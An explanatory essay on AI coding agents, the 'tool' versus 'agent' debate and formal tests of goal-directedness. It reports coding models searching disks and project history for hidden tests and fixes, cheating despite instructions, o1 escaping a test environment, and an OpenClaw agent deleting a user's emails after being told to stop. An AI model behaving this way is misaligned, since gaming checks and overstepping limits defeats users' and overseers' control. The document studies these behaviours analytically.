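# Judging Whether an AI Agent Is Out of Control, and Why It Is Not Enough to Call It a Tool

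## What an AI agent is, and what calling it a tool claims

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no approval of each step. The best-known agents write software. A programmer describes a fault in ordinary English, and a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them, runs the program and reports back. Other agents search the web, make purchases or deal with customers. A chatbot, by contrast, mainly answers what people type into it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026) pointed out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it.

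People argue about that room when an agent does something its operator (the person or organisation that set it to work) did not expect. Some conclude that the agent went rogue. Others reply that it is only a tool, so somebody must have built or used it badly. Both explanations were offered after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Judging such an episode requires some understanding of how an agent works, and care with the word "tool", because calling an agent a tool makes several claims at once.

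### One task, step by step

An agent has two parts, a language model and a harness. The model is a program that takes in text and returns more text. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and returns the results. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) writes that the model "never acts on its own" and reserves the word "agent" for the model working inside the harness.

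In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows an ordinary request through OpenAI's coding agent: a programmer asks it to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness first assembles a long text called the prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, including a command line and a web search, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it needs the user's permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the programmer's request.

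The harness sends all this to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and what to do with it. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a command to print the README. The harness runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt again. Now that the prompt includes the file, the next tool call can be an edit. The loop repeats until the model returns text with no tool call in it, in this case a message that the diagram is done. The programmer answers that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts over with the entire history in the prompt. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and unless the harness pauses for approval, nobody has to look at any of them as they happen.

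According to a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, "The model never runs anything." That's correct, and it explains some of the disagreement over the word "tool", because people describing the model and people describing the whole system can both be right and still seem to contradict each other. Without a harness, a model does nothing until somebody sends it text. Inside a loop, the same model issues one command after another for the harness to run, each prompted by the result of the last.

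The harness also handles memory. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model starts from a blank slate every time it runs, so the surrounding software must keep the conversation and replay it. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and carries on. The shorter version leaves out some information, which could include a restriction the user stated an hour earlier.

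Persistent memory means stored notes or files that carry information, including goals, from one session to the next. An agent might write down what it has finished and what remains, then read the file in a later session and continue. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that goes further by keeping the full record of a task outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read the record, resume from the last event and finish the task.

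### What an agent may do and what it can do

Tool access is an agent's ability to use other software, such as a browser, a command line, email or a payment account. Permissions, which are what the agent is allowed to do, are easily confused with affordances, which are what its surroundings make possible, whether allowed or not. If an agent is told to leave the customer database alone but can read a file containing the database password, it has the affordance to get into the database but not the permission.

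Some permissions are stronger than others. The note about folders in Bolin's example is text that the model reads, and the model can fail to follow it. A harness can also enforce a rule, for example by refusing to run any command outside an approved list until the user agrees.

Anthropic's engineers encountered the difference when they kept credentials, the digital keys to other services, in the same computing environment as the code their agents wrote. An attacker could get the credentials by planting a misleading instruction in something the model read, so that it searched its own environment. The engineers considered limiting what each credential could access, but decided that this would rely on a guess about what a model can't do with limited access, and that the guess would become less reliable as models improve. They moved the credentials out of the model's reach instead.

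A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. So an agent described as being "in a sandbox" can still have tools that run outside it.

Developers use sandboxes mainly for evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. Monitoring is a separate activity, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as inspecting systems while they run to spot problems. If nobody monitors an evaluation closely, its results arrive only after the agent has finished acting.

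### Why a trained model may chase the score

Training partly explains why an agent might do something other than what the programmer asked. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more likely. For coding, developers typically take an old bug from a public project, give the model the code from before the fix, and run hidden tests on the result. The method scales because no human has to judge each attempt, but it rewards any attempt that passes the tests, whether or not it fixes the bug.

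Reward hacking is earning the score without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives some early examples. A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball, so the person judging it thought it had grasped the ball. Nobody asked for either behaviour, but both scored well, so training made them more frequent.

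Gui gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each task three times per model. The models worked in a sandbox with no network connection and could read files but not change them. Gui had also removed the later history of each project, which would have contained the real fix. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Typically, a model tried to solve the task, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for a later version containing the fix. If that failed, some models searched the raw storage beneath the history, and some then searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. Such attempts were rare on easy tasks.

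Gui calls this a learned shortcut, picked up in training environments that did leak their answers. That is an inference, since the experiment only tested finished models. The count of attempts is also partly a judgement, because commands such as listing the installed software have innocent uses. But Rogero cites a study that makes the explanation more credible. In that study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, a model increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions as training went on.

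Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. In figures that Rogero reproduces from METR, another testing organisation, a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original instructions and in 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat." When asked to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended, it cheated in 95%. Those figures date from 2025 and are weak evidence of how often today's agents cheat in ordinary use, but they show that a trained tendency can conflict with a clear instruction and sometimes override it.

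### Three claims in one word

The tool view, which has serious defenders, is the claim that an AI system is adequately described as an instrument. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, wants people to see AI as a "human-directed tool" whose purposes come from outside it, and objects that talk of AI "agency" draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use these systems. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* defends the same view against the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent, not a tool.

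Someone who calls an AI system a tool may be making any of these claims:

- Use: the system acts only when somebody uses it.
- Aims: it has no aims beyond its user's.
- Responsibility: people answer for what it does.

The claims can come apart. A landmine goes off years after anybody last touched it, so the claim about use is false of it, yet it has no aims and whoever laid it is still to blame. A company answers for its clerks, who certainly have aims of their own. Four more familiar cases look like this:

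| | Acts only when used? | No aims beyond the user's? | Do people answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes: the person swinging it, or the maker if the head flies off |
| Thermostat | No: it switches the heating on while everyone sleeps | Yes: it holds the temperature somebody chose | Yes: owner, installer or maker |
| Chatbot | Mostly: it waits for a message | Doubtful: training can leave habits no user asked for | Yes: user and developer, in disputed shares |
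| Coding agent | No: one request can start hundreds of actions | Doubtful, and the habits now come with a command line | Yes: developer, operator and perhaps the suppliers of its tools |

A system can act unprompted and still be under control. A thermostat runs the boiler all night without anyone's involvement, but the householder knows what it will do, can see the dial, and can turn it off.

Chatbots already cast doubt on the claim about aims. In early 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Rogero summarises, a scoring system meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher marks to answers that mentioned such creatures. This habit is harmless in a chat window, where a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. But a coding agent's harness turns the model's text into commands, so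 a model in the habit of looking for hidden tests actually searches somebody's disk for them.

Rehak would not call such a habit an aim, because on Rehak's account agency requires an intention, an inner representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. Rehak attributes unwanted results to design choices, randomness or error. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses a less demanding definition, under which a system is goal-oriented if its complex behaviour tends to bring about a particular state of affairs, whether or not the system has any experience of having the goal. A model that tries one route to the hidden tests after another is goal-oriented by this definition, even if it has no intentions in Rehak's sense. The less demanding definition is the better one for supervising an agent, because it helps predict the next command, whereas calling the behaviour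 an error does not.

The claim about responsibility is different because it concerns what people owe one another, so no discovery about the machinery could refute it by itself. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it. Fortune (2026) likewise called the language of rogue and escaping AI convenient for the companies. The warning is a good one, but it gives no reason to think that agents act only when used or have no aims beyond the user's. A company can be fully answerable for a system that acts when no one is using it and has aims beyond the user's.

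### What to find out before saying that control was lost

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked two agents to help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. The email surprised Mollick even though he had earlier given the agent permission to send email, and he blamed himself for the mistake. A Tech Policy Press article on agent failures describes this gap, in which users ask for a task in ordinary language, permissions cover single operations, and the harm shows up in outcomes.

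To judge whether that was a tiny loss of control, one would want to know whether contacting the colleague served the task Mollick had set, whether he could have seen the message before it was sent, and whether he could have stopped it. Surprise alone doesn't settle the question, and neither does calling the agent a "tool".

When the stakes are higher, a person judging an episode still has to work out whether the agent was pursuing something beyond its instructions, and what its memory and tools enabled it to do. They also have to choose a definition of loss of control, since some writers count any failure to predict or steer a system, while others require that there be no clear way of regaining control. They then need to establish what the operator had authorised, and whether people could actually see what the agent was doing, redirect it and stop it at the time. If the episode began as a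 test, they also need to check whether the testers' supervision remained effective throughout. Even if control was never lost, they must separately determine who is responsible for the result.

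## Deciding whether a system is more than a tool

The debate over tools and agents began well before coding agents existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that developers build very capable AI to advise people rather than to act itself. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned that a machine far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit its own goals. Much of the later debate was about whether people would settle for AI that only gave advice. Separate research, much of it at DeepMind, examined how an observer could tell whether a system pursues a goal at all. That question bears directly on the claim that an AI system has no aims beyond its user's.

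### From tool AI to coding agents

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to reject it. He described a tool and an agent as two programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then reports that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to have a report wherever they can separate the calculation from the step after it, as they could in nearly all the software of the time. He saw no reason to expect a program that only reports to trick anyone, because it has no overall aim. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

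Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied that most of the difficulty lies in what the word "report" leaves out. A chess computer's actual reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree with billions of branches. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. So somebody has to define a good explanation in terms a program can optimise, and a program that picks explanations by their effect on the reader is doing more than displaying a result. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally just advises. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program places orders, all without waiting for a person's approval.

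Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not stick to tools even if tools were safer. A person who has to approve each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If approval takes up half the time of a trading decision, infinitely fast software only doubles the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly losing the games.

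Gwern also argues that a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same resources than one that cannot make these choices. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, since it can refrain from acting. The proof assumes, as Gwern admits, that the agent has had enough data to learn when to refrain. It also covers only performance, and a system that performs better may still be harder to stop.

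*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described AI as a growing collection of services, rejecting the single all-purpose agent that had dominated the discussion. Each service would perform a bounded task, and one such task would be developing new services. A translation system might benefit from knowing a lot of chemistry and history, but optimising it for quality and efficiency would focus all that knowledge on the text to be translated. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler did not regard services as automatically safe, and warned that competition might favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

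None of these accounts closely fits what happened next. Language models acquired broad knowledge mainly by predicting text, and for several years they mostly ran only when somebody typed a prompt, which is closer to what Karnofsky and Drexler had described. Gwern had thought the risk of an agent arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical, but changed position after seeing how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. Developers then put such models into harnesses and trained them on tasks, for roughly the commercial reasons Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about what users want, and adds that a later OpenAI model, o1, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

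Drexler's description still covers much of this. Bolin traced a request for a diagram through Codex, and that request is both a bounded service and work for an agent. An agent doesn't need an open-ended goal, although persistent memory can extend a task well past its original limits.

Karnofsky's separation is still literally possible too, since a harness can display each of the model's commands instead of running it. But it no longer provides the reassurance he drew from it. He pictured a program that maximises a quantity its programmers had written down. Nobody writes down the tendencies a language model will learn in training, and the coding models that Gui caught searching for hidden answers had learned one their users hadn't asked for. Displaying such a model's commands instead of running them protects the user's disk, but the same tendency can still shape the model's advice.

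### Predicting a system by its goals

Rehak, who defends the tool view, would call such a tendency an aim only if it involved an intention and a moment of conscious decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that anyone can apply from outside the system. An observer takes what he calls the intentional stance by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behavior on that basis. The stance is justified when the predictions are good. The observer can also take the physical stance, predicting from the laws of physics, or the design stance, predicting from what the system was built to do.

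*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The goal-based description works much better for the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, while a mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

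The tool view relies on the design stance, which predicts what a system will do from what it is for. If a coding agent is only a tool for fixing bugs, then knowing its purpose should be enough to predict its behavior. These predictions are usually right, but they fail in the cases that matter most to an overseer, as they did when Gui's models got stuck.

### Agent or device: ten moves on a grid

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal it pursues. The observer takes a set of possible devices and a set of possible agents, asks how probable each set made the observed behaviour, and compares:

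P(agent, given the moves) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability of the observed moves under the agent hypotheses, and D is the average under the device hypotheses. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered the two groups of hypotheses equally likely.

Suppose a small robot makes ten moves on a grid and stops. The only device under consideration moves at random, giving each move a probability of 1/4, so D is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. The agent hypothesis is that the robot was heading for a particular cell. There are 100 cells, all equally likely beforehand, and an agent heading for the right one would make each observed move with probability 0.9. So A is 1/100 × 0.9^10, or about 0.0035. (This ignores the other 99 cells, which would add only a little.) Dividing A by D gives odds of about 3,700 to 1 in favour of an agent.

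Dividing by 100 is the penalty for not having named the destination in advance. Without it, an observer could wait to see where the robot stopped and then claim that this had been its goal all along. The odds also depend on the 0.9. If two directions were equally good at every step, each could have a probability of only 0.45 under the agent hypothesis, and the odds would drop to less than 4 to 1.

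A better device hypothesis weakens the case for an agent further. Suppose the manufacturer ships the robot with 20 stored routes, one of which matches what it did, and that a robot following a stored route also makes each listed move with probability 0.9. Then D becomes 1/20 × 0.9^10, about 0.017, and the odds are 5 to 1 against an agent. Watching the robot repeat the journey would not help, because both hypotheses predict the same moves.

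A wall across the route would help separate the two hypotheses. A robot replaying a stored list of moves should keep attempting them, while a robot heading for a cell should go around the wall. Suppose the robot goes around, and four of its moves differ from the list. Each of those moves had a probability of 0.9 under the agent hypothesis, but only about 0.033 under the stored-route hypothesis, which splits 0.1 among the three unlisted directions.

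| Hypothesis | Probability of the first ten moves | Probability of the four detour moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.00000095 | 0.0039 |
| Follows one of 20 stored routes | 0.017 | 0.0000012 |
| Heads for one of 100 cells | 0.0035 | 0.66 |

The detour alone favours an agent over a stored route by about 530,000 to 1. The earlier odds were 5 to 1 in favour of a stored route, so the combined odds are about 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. The four moves in changed conditions gave much stronger evidence than the ten in the original conditions.

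A determined sceptic can always add another device, such as one that follows its list but moves along any wall it meets. If the devices include every computable program, one of them simulates agents, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description that is longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore call the resulting probability subjective, and it does depend on which descriptions the observer counts as simple.

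In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent hypothesis had the triangle heading for one balloon. Each device hypothesis was one of about 280 trillion possible tables that set the triangle's next move based on its last move and what was directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles and turned at every wall, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle changed targets halfway, the agent hypothesis did better only after the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals.

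### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Blocking the route is an informal version of the test that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues made precise in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. Their counterexample to purely observational tests is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Someone who only watched the rock stop the water might think that was its goal, but the rock would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

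They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the direction opposite to its choice. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30, so it should choose right.

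Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after cheese switches to the left. If instead the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite its choice, it should also switch, aiming left to land on the right. A mouse that chooses right throughout merely has a habit of choosing right. The experimenter can also find out which outcome matters to the mouse by cutting the link between its position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in how its choice affects its position, position was only a means of getting the cheese.

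This is a demanding test, and thermostats fail it. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt.

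A coding agent is a less clear case. Its model is usually frozen, but its harness keeps adding the results of earlier commands to the prompt, so its behaviour can change within a single task. When Gui removed the projects' later history, this blocked the easiest route to the answer, and some models looked for another. That looks like an agent going round a wall, but the models might also have been working in order through a list of places to look that they had learned in training. To find out, one could arrange for copied fixes to score nothing, make sure the model had learned this, and see whether it stopped searching.

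The test can also identify a system that only gives advice as more than a tool. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that aims for clicks as predicted by a model of the user. Suppose the developers built that model from data on how past users had reacted to recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy. On that reading, the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way, even though it only displays suggestions, as Karnofsky's tool would. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe on the grounds that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

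The method is limited because it requires experiments and can fail when its assumptions are false. For instance, it might treat two agents that share a goal as a single agent.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a way to quantify how goal-directed a system is. It draws on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour, and measures how much better than chance a suspected goal predicts a system's actions.

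First, the observer writes down a utility, a number saying how good each outcome would be if the system had that goal. Next comes a model of an imperfect pursuer of the goal, which takes better actions more often:

p(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

The number β sets how reliably the pursuer picks the best action. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost never errs. The observer then picks the β that best predicts what the system really did, and calculates:

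goal-directedness = average of [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and ln is the natural logarithm. For a decision problem with several steps, the values for the steps add up.

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average of ln p is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. Chance gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

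In tests on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, the score fell as the researchers made the system's moves more random, as it should. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the system still behaved perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the system was pursuing it.

By this measure, if a system can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An investigator should therefore be able to see signs of a long-term goal early, provided they measure the right things.

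A system's score for goal-directedness depends heavily on what is measured. Any system whose actions are fixed by its inputs gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it did, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it outputs. If a system strongly pursues a goal that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impossible after a real incident and may take too much computation for a large system. A low score means that the chosen measurements provided little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

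### Thermostats, frames and projection

The tests give different results for a thermostat, which looks like a problem for them. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues exclude it unless its designers are included, and it would presumably score well on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for keeping a room at 20 degrees. If a thermostat can pass a test of agency, it is unclear why it should matter that a coding agent passes.

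A system can pursue a goal and still be a tool. A thermostat, for example, pursues the temperature that the householder chose. Its behavior would refute the view that it is a tool only if it pursued some other temperature, and a test that only detects goal pursuit doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, because each property that philosophers have thought essential to agency is itself relative to one. For example, whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. For an AI agent, the answer can likewise depend on whether the observer counts the harness as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own method, since whether a variable counts as a goal can depend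 on which other variables the experimenter chose to include.

Abel and colleagues are probably right that agency is relative to a frame, but this is less of a problem than it might seem. Speed is also relative to a frame, and courts still convict people of speeding because everybody agrees to measure it against the road. Someone judging an episode with an AI agent needs to say what counts as the system (usually the model plus its harness, tools and stored notes) and which effects they are measuring. Two investigators who do this may still disagree, but they will know what they disagree about.

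The worry that people are projecting goals onto a system is harder to dismiss for language models than for robots on a grid. Language models learned from text written by people, who constantly describe themselves as wanting and planning things, so a model can write as if it had goals whether or not its behaviour is organised around any. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a reporting program as "wanting" something. When a language model writes "I want to finish this task", the sentence is little evidence either way about whether the model has goals.

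It helps to look at what a model changes in the world and ignore what it writes about itself. Even then, a test can be so artificial that the model may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, covering models up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the property but has significant weaknesses. That evidence came from few studies, narrow experiments, or both, and no study of any property gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use. The review found experiments on deceptive behaviour more robust than tests of what models know about themselves. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and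 the models are already old, so it is no reason to think that current agents lack goals.

### Agency by degrees

Treating agency as a matter of degree eases much of the disagreement. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces this idea to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and some initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. Coding agents clearly meet most of the weak notion, but Rehak's objection is about something like the stronger one.

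Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel go further in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and grade systems on four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far a system operates without human involvement
- efficacy, or how much it can affect its environment
- goal complexity, or how complicated the goals are that it can pursue
- generality, or how wide a range of roles and tasks it can handle

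A thermostat has high autonomy, a modest effect on one house, a very simple goal and no generality. AlphaGo could pursue a difficult goal, but only on a Go board. Karnofsky's ideal tool would be extremely general but have almost no autonomy or efficacy. A coding agent with a command line and an internet connection is fairly high in autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and its operator can quickly lower the first two by requiring approval for commands and disconnecting the network. Rating a system on these four properties is more useful to an overseer than deciding whether it is "really" an agent. Autonomy and efficacy affect how much could go wrong before anyone checks, and goal complexity and generality affect how hard it is to predict what would go wrong.

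Language models vary in how goal-directed they are. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how well models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic performed the separate parts of a task, and used this to estimate how well each could do on the whole task if it applied its full abilities. Most did worse than estimated. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. These were early-2025 models, so the scores are out of date. The study used goals set by the user, so a low score means that a model didn't make full use of its abilities for the user, which is a different problem from pursuing a different goal.

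### Those who still want tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known current defenders of something like the tool view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and compare it to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation, and the description can be right even if the prediction proves too cautious. They don't deny that AI can be powerful or dangerous, but they argue that controlling it doesn't require a technical breakthrough, and they recommend familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs.

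Narayanan and Kapoor use "tool" to make a claim about control, so none of the goal tests could refute it. An agent that finds its way around walls on a grid may still be easy to switch off. Their position would be hard to defend if ordinary safeguards, competently applied, repeatedly failed to control such systems. It would also be weaker if companies routinely left those safeguards out, though the technology might still be normal and just poorly managed.

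Yoshua Bengio has a similar preference for tools but has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. MacDermott and colleagues list Bengio and Dennett among the prominent researchers who have called for deliberately non-agentic systems. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use the theories to answer questions, and both would state how uncertain they were. The system would have no goals in the world and would take no actions. It could help with research, and it could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that other software could block the action if the risk was too high.

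This is recognisably Karnofsky's tool, but with a very different expectation about what gets built by default. Karnofsky thought AI would be a tool unless people deliberately built agents, while Bengio and colleagues think current training methods tend to produce agents, so that building a tool would take deliberate work. The proposal therefore doesn't support the view that existing systems are already tools. Gwern's objection that users may prefer something that acts also applies here, although the guardrail partly answers it by making a non-agent useful to people who insist on agents.

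### Where this leaves the word "tool"

Checking the claim that a system acts only when somebody uses it requires none of these tests. The harness's records will show whether the system kept issuing commands after the last human message. Both a robot replaying a stored route and a robot with a destination can do that. No test can confirm or refute the claim that people are responsible for what a system does.

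The tests are useful for the remaining claim, about aims, with one change. The user's own goal will often predict the behaviour better than chance, so an investigator also needs to check whether some other goal predicts it better. For a coding agent, the two goals might be "fix the bug" and "find the answer the graders are using".

Most commands are weak evidence of whether an agent is trying to fix the bug or looking for the answer, because an agent with either goal would read the project's files. But suppose an agent trying to fix the bug would search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code 1 time in 100, and an agent looking for the answer would do so 1 time in 5. Seeing that search multiplies the odds of the unwanted goal by 20. If only one agent in a hundred has that goal to begin with, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against it, and the investigator should look for a second, different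 sign before concluding anything.

Changing the effects of the agent's actions would again give better evidence. If the agent stops searching once copied answers earn nothing, it was searching to raise its score. If it carries on, it probably has a habit, as a mouse might have a habit of going right. Neither is what the user wanted, but they call for different precautions. Blocking the usual route may be enough to deal with a habit, but if the agent is pursuing a goal, the operator should expect it to try another route.

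## Working out what memory and tool access change

A coding agent that hunts for hidden answers can do only limited harm if it stops after one task and can't change any files. Memory can carry that tendency into the next task or lose the rule that restrained it, and tools determine what the agent can damage. Summer Yue had told an agent with both memory and tools to wait for her approval, but in February 2026 it deleted emails belonging to her.

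### Summer Yue's mailbox

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to stored files, other programs and messaging apps. Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026), but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

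Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Fortune reported that she lost her entire inbox, which seems exaggerated given the list of emails to keep. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of emails.

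Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness replaces a long history with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger it, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. That is probably right, but she hadn't ruled out another cause. Someone suggested that standing instructions to "be proactive" were responsible. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

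### What a summary leaves out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a laboratory version of the case. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and they asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness summarised it. The agent then received a scripted message such as "continue", which asked it to carry on but did not authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

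The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it and in 2 of the 25 that kept it. This makes Yue's explanation more credible, although the experiment used an open model from 2025 and can't establish what happened on her computer. Repeating the instruction straight after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. One summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

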